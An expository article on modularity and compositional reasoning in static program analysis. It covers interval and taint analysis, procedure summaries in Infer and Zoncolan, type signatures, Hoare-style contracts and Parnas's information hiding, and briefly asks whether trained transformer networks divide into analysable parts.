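# Modularity and compositional reasoning: how program analysis scales, and whether trained networks allow the same

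## What a module is, and why analysing parts costs less than analysing the whole

Modularity is the degree to which a system divides into parts, called modules, that affect one another only through a limited, known set of connections. A module's interface is everything through which it and the rest of the system can affect each other. A kettle's interface is the shape of the plug and the voltage at the socket. For a piece of a computer program, the interface is the values that go in, the values that come out, and any shared memory the piece touches. Compositional reasoning means drawing conclusions about a whole system from separate conclusions about its parts.

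Software engineers use compositional reasoning to check programs of many millions of lines. It could also help researchers find out which goals a trained neural network has learned, since nobody can understand a large network all at once. A learned goal is an outcome that a system's behaviour tends to bring about across situations because of what training put into its weights. Whether researchers can analyse a network piece by piece depends on whether it has pieces in the relevant sense. This section starts with program analysis because the idea has exact definitions and a long record of use there.

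### Judging a program from its text

Static analysis draws conclusions about a program's behaviour from its text, without running it. Testing runs the program on chosen inputs. It can reveal errors but can never show that none remain, as Møller and Schwartzbach point out at the start of their course notes, *Static Program Analysis* (2024). A static analysis can cover every possible run at once. It is typically used to check whether a division can ever have zero as its divisor, or whether text typed by an untrusted user can reach a database command unchecked.

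Rice's theorem limits what any such tool can do. Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation that if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. For example, suppose a tool could always tell whether a program will ever divide by zero. Take any program Q that contains no division, and add a division by zero at its end. The longer program divides by zero if and only if Q finishes, so the tool could also tell whether Q finishes. Alan Turing had already shown that no algorithm can do that for all programs. Practical tools therefore approximate. In *Abstract Interpretation*, an overview last updated in 2008, Cousot describes the available compromises. A tool may sometimes run forever, miss real violations, or warn of violations that cannot happen.

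Much of the theory takes the last option. An analysis is sound if it never declares a property to hold when some run of the program violates it. Sound analyses can raise many false alarms. Cousot and Cousot wrote in *Modular Static Program Analysis* (2002) that an analysis typically stays undecided on 5% of possible errors. In a program with 100,000 operations that might fail, that leaves 5,000 for people to check. They thought makers of ordinary commercial software could accept this, since the analysis will have found plenty of certain errors to fix, but that makers of safety-critical software usually couldn't.

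Many tools in use are unsound in some respect. *In Defense of Soundiness* (2015) describes unsoundness as ubiquitous among practical whole-program tools that claim to be both precise and scalable, and their builders treat soundness as one engineering choice among others. Ferrara, Hadarean and colleagues describe a similar situation in *Sound Static Program Analysis in Modern Software Engineering*, a report on an October 2025 seminar. They write that sound analysis has become indispensable in safety-critical embedded software, while many firms elsewhere rely on shallow checks of the program's text.

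Sound analysis is feasible only because of abstraction, which replaces exact program states with coarser descriptions that cover them, such as a range for a number. Cousot and Cousot work through a small example.

```
x := 1
while x < 1000:
    x := x + 1
```

During a run, x takes a thousand different values at the loop test. An interval analysis keeps just one range for each point in the program and writes one equation per point. The range at the test must cover the 1 that comes from the first line and also whatever comes back from the end of the loop. Inside the loop x has passed the test, so the range there is the same one cut off at 999, and adding one gives the range at the loop's end. The smallest ranges that satisfy all the equations together are 1 to 1000 at the test, 1 to 999 inside the loop and 2 to 1000 after the addition. Once the loop is over, x has failed the test and must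 be at least 1000, and the only such value in the range 1 to 1000 is 1000 itself. So the analysis finds the exact final value without executing anything. (It need not climb to 1000 in steps of one either. A device called widening jumps ahead when a bound keeps growing, and a second device, narrowing, trims back the overshoot.)

Tracking only a variable's range can cause false alarms. If one branch of a program sets x to 1 and the other sets it to 9, the analysis records a range of 1 to 9 after the branches meet. It then warns that a later division by x − 5 could divide by zero, although x is never 5.

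### The arithmetic of division

Suppose a program runs fifty procedures (named pieces of code that other code can call) one after another, and each contains three independent yes-or-no branches. Each procedure has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 paths through it. Any path through the first procedure can precede any path through the second, so the numbers multiply, and the whole program has 8<sup>50</sup> paths, about 10<sup>45</sup>. A machine that checked a billion paths a second would need more than 10<sup>28</sup> years to check them all. Checking each procedure separately means checking only 8 × 50 = 400 paths.

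That comparison overstates the benefit of dividing a program, because the figure of 10<sup>45</sup> applies to naive enumeration, whereas real whole-program tools merge branches. Where two branches meet, an interval analysis joins their ranges into one and continues with that, so 150 branches require 150 merges. Merging may lose some precision. According to Cousot, merging at every junction gives the same answer as following each path to its end and merging only there, provided that the abstract operations preserve unions. Otherwise it gives a coarser answer.

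Path explosion is a real problem for tools that follow paths one by one, mainly test generators. These tools run a program while recording which conditions on the input led it down its path, then solve for an input that leads down a different path. Sen, Necula and colleagues point out in *MultiSE* that the number of feasible paths often grows exponentially with path length, and they again address this by merging paths. Godefroid's *Compositional Dynamic Test Generation* (2007) instead divides the program by function. If a program has n functions with at most b paths each, his method explores at most n × b paths, while a search that treats the program as one flat function may explore exponentially many. On part of the message parser in a 30,000-line telephony library, the number of runs his tool needed grew in proportion to the size of the message. However, Godefroid notes that the method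 moves some of the work into a logic solver, whose running time is exponential in b in the worst case.

A tool that already merges can still save time by dividing a program if analysis time grows faster than program size, as it often does. If time grew only in proportion to size, fifty small analyses would take as long as one big one. Some of the pointer and control-flow analyses in Møller and Schwartzbach's course use a cubic-time solver, so doubling the program can multiply the time by eight. With cubic growth, analysing fifty equal parts takes 1/2,500 of the time needed for the whole program, not counting the time needed to combine the results. That saving is much smaller than the path count suggests, and is a fairer estimate of what a merging tool stands to gain.

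How large a program an analysis can handle also depends on its precision. In 2002, Cousot and Cousot reported that very imprecise analyses could handle over 1.4 million lines in seconds or minutes, that precise ones which track relations between variables could handle over 120,000 lines in hours or days, and that the most detailed ones could handle only a few hundred lines. The speeds are long out of date, but the range is notable, since the least precise analyses handled programs several thousand times larger than the most detailed ones could. Cousot and Cousot proposed using the precise methods on small parts and then combining the results with a fast global pass.

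Experience at Facebook suggests that something like this works. Distefano, Fähndrich and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook*, report that Zoncolan, a tool that traces untrusted input through code, analyses more than 100 million lines in under 30 minutes on a 24-core server. They explain that the tool needs to visit each procedure only a few times and can analyse many of them in parallel. Apart from procedures that call each other in a circle, the total time can be a weighted sum of the times for the individual procedures. They also credit carefully chosen abstractions, without which analysing even one procedure could take too much computation.

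### What makes an analysis compositional

"Compositional" has several meanings. In *Compositional Shape Analysis by means of Bi-Abduction* (2011), Calcagno, Distefano and colleagues call a program analysis compositional if it computes its result for a composite program from its results for the parts. They take the idea from the philosopher Gottlob Frege, who held that the meaning of a compound expression comes from the meanings of its parts. The opposite is a whole-program analysis, which needs all the code and analyses it together.

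They stress that the definition presupposes that one can analyse a part without having the complete program. A tool that visits procedures one at a time but needs to see every caller before it can finish any of them doesn't qualify. A compositional tool can analyse a program that is still half written. It can also store its results and, when a programmer changes one procedure, redo only that procedure (or the group of mutually recursive procedures it belongs to), which matters in a codebase that changes thousands of times a day. If the abstraction works badly for the data structures in one procedure, the results for other procedures can still be precise, whereas in a whole-program analysis the imprecision may spread until the results are useless even for easy code.

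Being compositional is a property of the analysis method, not of the system under study, so a compositional method can be applied to a program that isn't modular. If the program's parts depend heavily on one another, the method will still return true results for each part, but those results will be useless.

### Interference

Cousot and Cousot give the entanglement a precise form. For a program with parts 1 to n, they write the facts that an analysis is after as the solution of a system of equations:

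$$Y = F(Y, X_1, \ldots, X_n)$$

$$X_i = F_i(Y, X_1, \ldots, X_n) \quad \text{for } i = 1, \ldots, n$$

Here X<sub>i</sub> stands for the facts about part i, such as the range of each of its variables at each point. Y stands for global facts about the program, such as the ranges of variables that every part can access. F<sub>i</sub> is a rule that an analyser derives from the text of part i. It takes facts about everything and returns facts about part i. F does the same for the program as a whole.

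The difficulty is that the brackets contain Y and the facts about all the other parts, as well as X<sub>i</sub>. Having X<sub>i</sub> on both sides of its own equation is harmless, since any loop has that effect (the range at the loop test above also depended on itself). The other terms cause interference, which means that working out the facts about one part requires the facts about the rest, and those may in turn depend on the facts about the first part.

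For example, a program might have two procedures: `share`, which returns 100 / d, where d is a variable that the whole program can see, and `setup`, which sets d to 4 or 5. We can't tell from the text of `share` alone whether the division is safe. That depends on the range of d, which belongs to Y, and that range depends on what `setup` does.

In a well-organised program, most of the terms in the brackets make no difference. In Cousot and Cousot's definition, part i depends on part j only if some change in X<sub>j</sub>, with everything else held fixed, changes what F<sub>i</sub> returns. If these dependences form no cycles, an analyser can start with the parts that depend on nothing and then move to the parts that depend on them. If there is a cycle, the analyser has to solve the parts on it together. In the worst case those parts make up the entire program, and the separate analysis becomes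 a global one.

### Four ways to break the dependence

Cousot and Cousot distinguish four methods for analysing a part without first solving for everything else. The mildest is to simplify the part's equations first and solve them later. For `share`, the analyser reduces the equations to the one that matters, 100 divided by d, and waits to solve it until the range of d is known. This loses no precision but saves little work. Simplification often shrinks the problem only by a constant factor, and the repeated solving, which takes the most computation, still happens at the end for the whole program. Cousot and Cousot think this is why the approach does not scale to very large programs.

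At the other extreme, the analyser can assume the worst by treating everything outside `share` as unknown. It then has to allow for d being zero, so it raises a false alarm. However, each part can be analysed on a different machine, and after a change only the altered part has to be re-analysed before the global step. The method is therefore very efficient, but it is often too imprecise to be useful.

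Another option is to ask the programmer for an interface, which here states that d is always at least 1. The analyser checks `share` on that assumption, then separately checks that `setup` ensures it. The second check is essential because the result for `share` depends on the assumption being true. Ideally, each part should assume as little and guarantee as much as possible, so that neither side's source code is needed to check the other. Type declarations work this way, and so do contracts, which state what a procedure's callers must ensure and what they get in return. The drawback is that somebody has to write these conditions down, although an analyser can sometimes generate them.

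The last method keeps the unknowns symbolic, using d<sub>0</sub> for the value of d on entry. `share` then returns 100 / d<sub>0</sub> and is safe if d<sub>0</sub> is not zero. When the range 4 to 5 arrives from `setup`, the analyser substitutes it for d<sub>0</sub>, finds no zero in it and raises no alarm. It doesn't need to reread the code of `share` for this caller or any other. Programmers call reusable results like this procedure summaries.

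Cousot and Cousot illustrate the symbolic method with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a recursive procedure moves n disks from a first peg to a second by way of a third. Let a, b and c be the numbers of disks on the three pegs afterwards, and a<sub>0</sub>, b<sub>0</sub> and c<sub>0</sub> the numbers before. The analysis derives

$$a = a_0 - n, \quad b = b_0 + n, \quad c = c_0, \quad n \geq 1$$

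and this holds for every call that finishes, whatever the starting position. (The condition n ≥ 1 comes out by itself; without it the recursion would never end.) For a call that starts with all n disks on the first peg, substitution gives 0, n and 0.

The symbolic method needs an abstraction that can express relations, such as "a is n less than it was". Plain ranges can't, so with them the method ends up assuming the worst unless the user helps. Abstractions that can express relations take more computation, which is another reason to use them on small parts.

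Analysts also mix the methods. They can start from worst-case assumptions, analyse every part, and use the results as better assumptions for the next round. Each round can sharpen the answer, and it is safe to stop after any of them. Ferrara and colleagues record that Dirk Beyer presented a related system for C programs at the 2025 seminar. It divides a program into blocks and checks them in parallel. A block's check can restart whenever the check of a neighbouring block produces new information about which states can reach it or which would lead to an error.

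### The parts of a neural network

A neural network is also a program, in the sense that a computer executes it, but its human-written code is short, and reading it is little help in predicting what the network will do. The behaviour comes mostly from the weights, a very large set of numbers (billions in current language models) set by training.

The basic unit of a neural network is the neuron. It takes a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a fixed non-linear function to the sum, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. In the simplest networks, a layer is a group of neurons that take the same inputs, and its outputs are the inputs of the next layer.

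Language models mostly use a design called the transformer. It cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and keeps for each token a running vector, a list of typically some thousands of numbers. This vector is the residual stream. Every layer of a transformer reads from it and adds to it, in two steps:

$$x \leftarrow x + \text{attention}(x), \qquad x \leftarrow x + \text{neurons}(x)$$

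Attention moves information between positions in the text. For each token, it scores the relevance of that token and every earlier one, then adds a blend of information from those positions, weighted by the scores, to the token's vector. A layer usually has many attention heads that do this in parallel, each with its own weights. The neurons then process each position separately. After the last layer, a final set of weights turns the vector into a probability for every possible next token. This description omits small rescaling operations.

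The weights start out random. Training by gradient descent runs the network on sample text, expresses the error of its predictions as a single number, the loss L, and computes for every weight w how the loss would respond to a tiny change in it. Then it moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

where η sets the size of the step. Developers repeat this over enormous amounts of text.

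A transformer's diagram shows named parts in a fixed order. Within a single pass no part depends on a later one, so the dependencies form no cycle. In the notation of the interference equations, each attention head or group of neurons is a part i, and the residual stream corresponds to the global facts Y. Any part can read the whole stream and add to any of it, so the diagram doesn't show which of the stream's thousands of numbers a given part uses, or which later parts use what it adds. The stream may also carry more features (properties of the input that the network represents) than it has dimensions, in directions that overlap slightly. This is called superposition, and it would let parts interfere with each other even when they work with different features.

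Programmers deliberately keep interfaces narrow because they have to maintain the code. Nothing built into gradient descent favours narrow interfaces. It adjusts every weight based on the current values of all the others, and the ordinary loss measures prediction error, not interface width. Modules might still form if they help with prediction, but researchers can only find out by examining trained networks. They need to learn how much one must know about the rest of a network to judge one part of it, just as Cousot and Cousot needed to learn this about programs.

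## Procedure summaries: analysing a function once and reusing the result

The natural part of a program to examine is the procedure, called a function or method in many languages. A tool that relies on procedure summaries, such as the Towers of Hanoi formulas above, has to compute one for every procedure in the codebase. It has to summarise each procedure before it analyses any others that call it.

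### From the bottom up

*Building your own compositional static analyzer with Infer.AI*, by Blackshear, Distefano and Villard, describes how Facebook's analyser Infer does this. Infer first builds a call graph, which has an arrow from each procedure to every procedure it calls. If the choice of procedure depends on an object's type at run time, the graph needs an arrow to every candidate. Infer then puts procedures that call each other in a cycle into one group. Treating each group as a single item removes the cycles from the graph, so Infer can list the items with callees before callers.

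The analyser then works through the list. It can analyse a procedure that makes no calls from that procedure's text alone, and it stores the resulting summary in a database. When it later reaches a call to that procedure, it looks up the summary, substitutes the actual arguments for the parameters and continues.

The drawback of this order is that the analyser has no information about a procedure's callers when it writes the summary. The summary therefore has to be true for any caller, including those not yet written.

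### A taint analysis of three functions

Taint analysis looks for ways that text from an untrusted user can reach a sensitive operation. Text is tainted if a user could have chosen any of it. In the following program, `web_input` returns whatever a visitor typed into a form, and `run_sql` sends a command to a database.

```
function quote(s):
    return "'" + s + "'"

function lookup(name):
    run_sql("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = " + quote(name))

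function show_profile():
    lookup(web_input("name"))
```

The program is unsafe. `quote` puts quotation marks around the name but leaves any quotation marks inside it unchanged, so a visitor can type one to end the name early and then add database instructions. No single function contains the whole mistake, because the visitor's text enters in `show_profile` and causes the harm in `lookup`.

| Function | Summary |
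|---|---|
| `quote` | If `s` is tainted, the return value is tainted. |
| `lookup` | If `name` is tainted, tainted text reaches `run_sql`. |
| `show_profile` | Tainted text reaches `run_sql`, whoever the caller is. |

The analyser starts with `quote`, because it calls neither of the others. Joining strings preserves taint, which gives the summary in the table. In `lookup`, the analyser applies that summary with `name` in place of `s`. It finds that the result goes into the database command, and records that this is dangerous if `name` is tainted. It can't report an error yet, because the source of `name` depends on the caller. In `show_profile` the argument comes from `web_input`, so the condition holds and the analyser reports an error. If another function calls `lookup("admin")`, the analyser can use the same summary of `lookup` to conclude that the call is safe, because the programmer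 fixed the name in advance.

These summaries leave out nearly everything about the functions, including the wording of the command and the name of the table, because this question is only about where user-controlled text can go.

### Recursion

When a procedure calls itself, its summary depends on itself, so the analyser starts with a summary that is too small and enlarges it until it stops changing.

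```
function pick(a, b, n):
    if n == 0:
        return a
    return pick(b, a, n - 1)
```

The analyser first assumes that no parameter can affect the taint of the return value. On the first pass it finds that `a` can, through the first `return`. On the second pass it applies this provisional summary to the inner call, whose first argument is `b`, and so adds `b` to the summary. A third pass changes nothing, so the analyser stops. This stable result is called a fixpoint. When several procedures call each other, the analyser repeats the passes over the whole group.

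This process must end because `pick` has three parameters, so there are at most three flows to find. An analysis that tracks numeric ranges may never end, because a range can keep growing. Suppose `depth(n)` returns 0 when n is 0 and otherwise returns `depth(n - 1) + 1`. The analysis would compute the result's range as 0 to 0, then 0 to 1, then 0 to 2, and so on forever. When a bound keeps growing, widening replaces it with infinity so that the analysis finishes. The resulting summary is true but establishes only that the result is never negative.

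### A billion contexts

A calling context is a chain of calls by which execution reaches a procedure. A program might have 31 procedures, p<sub>0</sub> to p<sub>30</sub>, in which each one except the last calls the next in two places. Then p<sub>1</sub> has two calling contexts, p<sub>2</sub> has four, and p<sub>30</sub> has 2<sup>30</sup>, or 1,073,741,824. A tool that followed every call afresh would analyse p<sub>30</sub> that many times. A bottom-up tool analyses each procedure once and applies a stored summary at each of the 60 call sites.

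The difference also appears in real programs, though they are less regular. *A Correspondence between Two Approaches to Interprocedural Analysis in the Presence of Join*, by Mangal, Naik and Yang, compares two ways of working out which objects each variable in a Java program may refer to. One tool distinguished contexts by the last k calls in the chain, and the other used summaries. On ten programs of 400,000 to 900,000 bytecodes (compiled Java instructions), the first tool could not handle k above 2. Even at k = 2, it had to analyse four to seven times as many contexts as the summary-based tool, which proved up to 46% more of the properties being checked.

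Their summaries were less general than bottom-up ones. The tool stored one result for each abstract state in which a procedure started, and analysed the procedure again when a call began in a new state. Calls to the procedure that began in the same abstract state shared a result, whatever chain of calls had led to them.

### Where the method came from, and what it costs

Much of the early research on data flow analysis either ignored procedures or relied on overestimates of what a call could do. In *Two Approaches to Interprocedural Data Flow Analysis*, a 1978 technical report formally published in 1981, Micha Sharir and Amir Pnueli proposed treating a call as one large operation and describing its effect as a function from the facts that hold before the call to the facts that hold after it. They named this the functional approach.

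In one of their examples, a compiler looks for repeated computations it can remove. A main program computes a × b, calls a procedure p, and computes a × b again. If a is zero, p returns at once. Otherwise p subtracts one from a, calls itself and recomputes a × b before returning. The functional approach shows that the product is up to date whichever way p returns, so the compiler can delete the main program's second computation. Older methods would usually treat the product as possibly out of date, because p changes a.

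Sharir and Pnueli proved that their method gives the most precise answer available if the set of abstract states is finite and merging states loses no information. This is the answer one would get by following every path separately, counting only paths on which each return goes back to the call that started it. Without this restriction on paths, tainted text could enter `quote` from one caller and appear to come out at another.

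If the set of states is infinite, the method may never finish. One example is a procedure that may add one to a variable A, call itself and then subtract one. An analyser that works with particular values needs the effect on 1 to find the effect on 0, the effect on 2 to find the effect on 1, and so on forever. An analyser that keeps A symbolic finds in two rounds that the procedure leaves A unchanged. But the symbolic analyser also fails to finish on a slightly different procedure, which adds larger amounts once A reaches 100.

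Storing a procedure's effect was another problem, because the obvious way is a table with a row for every possible starting state. If each of 100 variables may or may not be tainted, the table has 2<sup>100</sup> rows, about 10<sup>30</sup>. In 1995, Reps, Horwitz and Sagiv showed in *Precise Interprocedural Dataflow Analysis via Graph Reachability* that a large class of problems doesn't need such a table. Their algorithm requires a finite set of facts, such as "x is tainted", and a way to work out each statement's effect one fact at a time. This is possible for taint, because x + y is tainted if x is tainted or if y is, and each can be checked separately. The algorithm doesn't handle problems in which a fact arises only when two others hold together.

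Under these conditions, a summary is a set of arrows from facts that hold before the call to facts that hold after it. Facts that arise regardless of what held before, such as the taint of text from `web_input`, have arrows from an extra starting point. With D facts there are at most (D + 1)<sup>2</sup> arrows, or 10,201 for 100 variables. Chaining two summaries gives another summary within the same limit.

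The analysis then becomes a search for routes through a graph. A fact may hold at some point in the program if a route leads to it from the program's start, with every return matched to its call. In the worst case, the running time of the algorithm is

$$O(E \cdot D^3)$$

where E is the number of edges in the program's flow graph, meaning steps from one statement to a possible next one, including calls and returns. The O means that, for large inputs, the time is at most some fixed multiple of the expression in brackets. If a program doubles in length and the number of facts stays the same, the bound doubles. If the number of facts doubles too, the bound grows sixteenfold. So the time stays roughly proportional to program size only if each procedure's analysis can ignore most of the facts about other procedures. For simpler problems, in which no fact affects any other, the bound falls to O(E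 · D).

Reps and colleagues tested the algorithm on four C programs of about 900 to 2,400 lines, looking for variables that a program might use before giving them a value. They compared it with a cruder search that let a function return to any of its callers. With 70 to 142 facts, the precise algorithm took 1.3 to 3.4 times as long. It reduced warnings from 127 to 11 on one program, but only from 775 to 767 on another. The programs were tiny even for 1995, and the tests did not account for two pointers referring to the same memory.

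### When summaries grow too large

The saving in the 31-procedure example depends on summaries staying small. Blackshear and colleagues had trouble keeping them small when they built an analysis for data races. In a data race, two threads (parts of a program that run at the same time) access the same memory at once, and at least one of them writes to it. Each summary lists the memory that its procedure accesses without protection. A programmer who gets a warning wants to see the chain of calls that leads to the access, so one early design stored the whole chain in the summary.

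In the 31-procedure example, that design would need more than a billion chains in the summary of p<sub>0</sub> for a single unprotected access in p<sub>30</sub>. The exponential growth would have moved from the number of analyses into the size of the summaries. In Blackshear and colleagues' own illustration, each summary has one entry of its own plus two for every entry in the summaries it draws on. By that rule, the seven procedures in their example have summaries of 1, 1, 3, 7, 11, 23 and 61 entries. (Their slides give slightly lower figures for the last three because of a slip in the arithmetic.)

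The remedy was to store only the next call on the way to each access. Infer assembles the full chain for programmers only when it has a warning to print. It looks up the summary of the procedure in the stored call, finds the next call there, and continues until it reaches the access.

Conditions in a summary can multiply in the same way. A procedure with three independent branches may have eight possible outcomes. If its summary keeps all eight separate, the analysis of a caller that uses two such procedures in a row may have to cover 64 combinations. Distefano and colleagues, in their 2019 account of Facebook's tools, recommend abstractions that limit or avoid such alternatives. For example, the taint summary of `pick` can list at most three flows to the return value, however long the function becomes.

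A summary can also record too little. When a thread has just created an object, no other thread can reach it yet, so writing to it is safe. But if a procedure writes to an object it received as an argument, the procedure's code alone doesn't show whether other threads can reach that object. If the summary records only the write, the analysis warns about every call, including those that pass a new object. Infer avoids these false alarms by adding one condition to the write in its summary, "unless the caller owns the object".

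Dividing the work by procedure does not by itself make an analysis fast. In the abstract for his keynote, *Using static analysis to scale security at Meta*, Logozzo (2022), one of Zoncolan's designers, lists "modular implies scalable" among the myths he planned to debunk.

### Zoncolan and Infer at Facebook

Zoncolan performs taint analysis on code written in Hack, the language of Facebook's website. The full run described above averaged over 55,000 lines a second. Zoncolan uses a graph of methods and their potential callers to determine which methods it can analyse in parallel. In one bug that it can catch, a web form's address included a member number that an attacker could alter. By replacing the number with a path to a different form, the attacker could make the victim's browser submit a request to delete the victim's account.

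Distefano and colleagues report that Zoncolan found 43.3% of the severe security bugs at the company, more than either manual reviews or reports from outside researchers. Staff acted on about 80% of its reports. They also knew of about 11 bugs that it should have found but missed, though this count includes only bugs discovered in other ways, so the total number missed is unknown.

By 2022, Logozzo was reporting that tools of this type could analyse hundreds of millions of lines of code in under an hour and had automatically detected over half of the vulnerabilities found across Meta's apps. More recent accounts describe static analysis as one component of larger privacy systems. *PrivacyCAT* (2024) describes a system, used at WhatsApp for two years, that combines static taint analysers with ones that observe running code. Meta (2025) describes tracing personal data, such as the religious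 views that people enter in Facebook Dating, by static analysis, by monitoring running programs and by matching inputs to outputs. In 2026, Jha and Aydin, in *Architecting Scalable Data Lineage Graph for Privacy Compliance and Agentic Analysis*, described graphs of such flows with billions of connections, though the size of these graphs doesn't show how fast summary-based analysis now runs.

Infer checks Java, C, C++ and Objective-C, and its main analysis uses a logic for reasoning about memory. It found a fault in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The code called the procedure `X509_gmtime_adj`, stored the result and immediately read a field from it. That procedure sometimes returns null, a pointer to nothing, and reading a field through it normally crashes the program. Infer's trace of where the null comes from goes five procedures deep and reaches the instruction that returns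 it at call depth 4. The full trace passes through eight procedures in six files. Because Infer had already summarised each procedure, at the faulty line it only had to check whether null was among the possible results.

Engineers at Facebook reported that after several hours they couldn't tell whether the conditions for the crash could arise. An OpenSSL developer fixed it anyway by adding a null check. Other parts of the library already had such checks, which suggests that the risk was worth guarding against. Bugs that span procedures are common. When Facebook's engineers reviewed recent bug fixes in 2017, over half of those for null pointers, data races and security problems involved more than one procedure. A tool that looked at each procedure in isolation would have missed those bugs.

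### Re-analysing only what changed

A bottom-up summary depends only on the procedure's own text and the summaries of the procedures it calls, so an edit's effects can spread only upwards, from a procedure to its callers. Suppose a programmer changes `quote` so that it makes any quotation marks in the name harmless, and tells the analyser to treat its result as safe. The summary of `quote` changes, so the analyser has to redo `lookup`. The summary of `lookup` changes too, so the analyser redoes `show_profile`, and the alarm disappears. If the programmer had only renamed a variable in `quote`, its summary would have stayed the same and the analyser could have stopped after redoing `quote`.

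Reusing summaries saved Facebook's engineers most of the analysis time when they re-analysed OpenSSL, which has over 300,000 lines in 700 files. Infer first took 5 minutes to translate the code into its internal language and another 22 minutes to analyse it on one processor. After the engineers fixed the null-pointer bug by editing one file, Infer took 41 seconds to translate and analyse the change.

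Blackshear and colleagues also mention a mode that needs less computation, in which the analyser redoes only the edited procedures and ignores their callers. This is enough to find errors inside the edited procedures, but an edit can also cause errors in unedited code. If a programmer later removed the protection from `quote`, the analyser should raise an alarm in `show_profile`, but it would not do so if it reanalysed only `quote`.

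Facebook found that speed affected whether programmers used the results. Infer originally ran every night on the whole Android codebase. Its developers picked 20 to 30 problems from the output and assigned them to the programmers who seemed best able to fix them. Almost nobody fixed them, even though the developers believed fewer than 20% of the reports were false alarms. They then had Infer comment on each change during code review, when other programmers read the change before it joins the main codebase. The fix rate went from near zero to over 70%, with the same analysis and rate of false alarms.

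Programmers said that a nightly report interrupted other work and often concerned code they had never dealt with, whereas during review they already had the code in mind. The comparison wasn't controlled. The nightly sample was small, and in review Infer normally reported only problems that the change had introduced, which may be easier to fix than old ones. Still, review comments have to arrive while the change is being discussed. Infer took about 15 minutes on average to check a change, including fetching and building the code, while a whole-program run could take more than an hour.

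## Types and contracts: checking each part against a declared interface

An analyser that computes its own summaries has to read a procedure before it can analyse the procedure's callers. Programmers can remove that dependence by writing the summaries themselves, which is the interface method that Cousot and Cousot describe. The most common written summary is the type signature, which gives the types of a function's parameters and result. The compiler checks the function's body against the signature once, and checks every call against the signature alone.

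### A summary that the compiler enforces

Types usually separate numbers from text, but programmers can define finer ones. Suppose the unsafe database program above defines a type `Query` for commands that are safe to send to the database, and uses `Text` for all other strings.

```
function quote(s: Text) -> Text
function run_sql(command: Query) -> Rows

function lookup(name: Text) -> Rows:
    return run_sql("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = " + quote(name))
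```

The compiler rejects `lookup` because joining two pieces of `Text` gives more `Text`, and `run_sql` accepts only a `Query`. To find the mistake, the compiler needs the signatures of `quote` and `run_sql` but not their bodies. The programmer then has to build the command with a function that returns a `Query`, and a reviewer has to check only that function to confirm that the visitor's text becomes harmless.

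A declared signature also limits how much code must be rechecked after an edit. If `quote` is edited, Infer may have to reanalyze its callers too, but a type checker rechecks only `quote`. As long as the new body fits the old signature, the callers' checks remain valid because they used only that signature. Checking against a declared signature loses some precision, however. The computed taint summary showed that `lookup("admin")` was harmless, whereas the type checker rejects `lookup` regardless of the caller.

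In many languages, a function's signature leaves out its effects on memory. If a function receives a shopping cart, for example, callers have to read the body to find out whether it may alter the cart. Signatures in Rust, a language for low-level software, include this information.

```
fn total(cart: &Cart) -> u32
fn add_item(cart: &mut Cart, item: Item)
fn checkout(cart: Cart) -> Receipt
```

`&Cart` lends the cart to the function for reading, so anyone reading a caller of `total` knows that the call leaves the cart's contents unchanged, however long the body of `total` is. `&mut Cart` lends the cart for changing, and the compiler makes sure that no other code uses it until the loan ends. A plain `Cart` hands the cart over permanently, so the caller can't use it after `checkout`.

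Infer's summaries needed the condition "unless the caller owns the object" to avoid false alarms about data races. In Rust, ownership is part of the types, and the compiler uses it to rule out data races in ordinary code. A reader may still have to look at the code behind a signature where a library type allows changes through a shared reference, which normally permits only reading, or where programmers have marked code as `unsafe` to get around certain checks.

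### Preconditions and postconditions

Most type systems can't express that a list is in ascending order. Contracts can, because they may use any logical statement. The standard notation, the Hoare triple, goes back to work by Tony Hoare in 1969:

$$\{P\}\; C \;\{Q\}$$

Under a contract, if the precondition P holds before the code C runs, and C finishes, then the postcondition Q holds afterwards. Suppose a procedure `find` searches a list for a value by repeatedly checking the middle item and discarding half the list. Its precondition is that the list is in ascending order, and its postcondition is that the result is a position of the value, or −1 if the value is absent. Someone verifying the body may assume the list is in order, while someone verifying a caller must prove that it is and may then rely on the result, so neither needs to see the other's code.

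Triples combine by a simple rule, in which the statements above the line justify the one below:

$$\frac{\{P\}\; C_1 \;\{R\} \qquad \{R\}\; C_2 \;\{Q\}}{\{P\}\; C_1;\, C_2 \;\{Q\}}$$

If C<sub>1</sub> sorts the list and C<sub>2</sub> is a call to `find`, then R is "the list is in ascending order", and R is all that the two proofs have in common. (It is also a poor contract for sorting, since a procedure that simply emptied the list would satisfy it.)

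Assume-guarantee reasoning extends this to parts that run concurrently. A verifier proves each part's guarantee under assumptions about the other parts, then checks that the other parts' guarantees imply those assumptions. The danger is that the assumptions may be circular.

Suppose x and y both start at 0. Component A waits until y is 1 and then sets x to 1. Component B waits until x is 1 and then sets y to 1. A therefore guarantees that x eventually becomes 1, assuming y does, and B guarantees that y eventually becomes 1, assuming x does. Both components wait forever, although using each guarantee to discharge the other's assumption would imply that both variables eventually become 1.

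Some circular arguments are valid, though. Suppose instead that at every tick of a clock, A sets x to the value y had one tick earlier, and B sets y to the value x had one tick earlier. Both start at 0, and we want to show that they stay at 0. If y has been 0 up to tick n, then x is 0 at tick n + 1, and the same holds with x and y exchanged. So both are 0 at tick 1, then at tick 2, and so on.

This circular reasoning becomes valid for safety properties, which can only fail at a definite moment, if each guarantee must hold for one step longer than the assumption behind it and everything holds at the start. If x or y ever stopped being 0, then at the first tick when that happened, the component responsible would have broken its guarantee while its assumption still held. The argument doesn't work for a claim that something eventually happens, because such a claim has no first moment of failure.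 To prove one, a verifier has to break the circle in another way, for example by showing that A will set x to 1 without waiting for B.

### What a module should hide

Contracts are much easier to write if the boundaries between parts are in sensible places. Parnas (1972) compared two designs for an indexing program in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*. The program reads lines of text, forms every rotation of each line by repeatedly moving its first word to the end, and prints all the rotations in alphabetical order.

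Parnas thought most programmers would make each step a module: input, rotation, sorting and output. These modules share tables in memory, so they all depend on how the tables store the text. His alternative has a separate storage module, with functions such as one that returns a given character of a given word in a given line. The other modules call these functions, so they don't depend on how the storage module stores the text.

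The original program saved space by packing four characters into each unit of memory. Dropping the packing later would mean changing every module in the step-by-step design, but only the storage module in the alternative. Parnas's criterion is that each module should hide a design decision from the others, ideally one likely to change.

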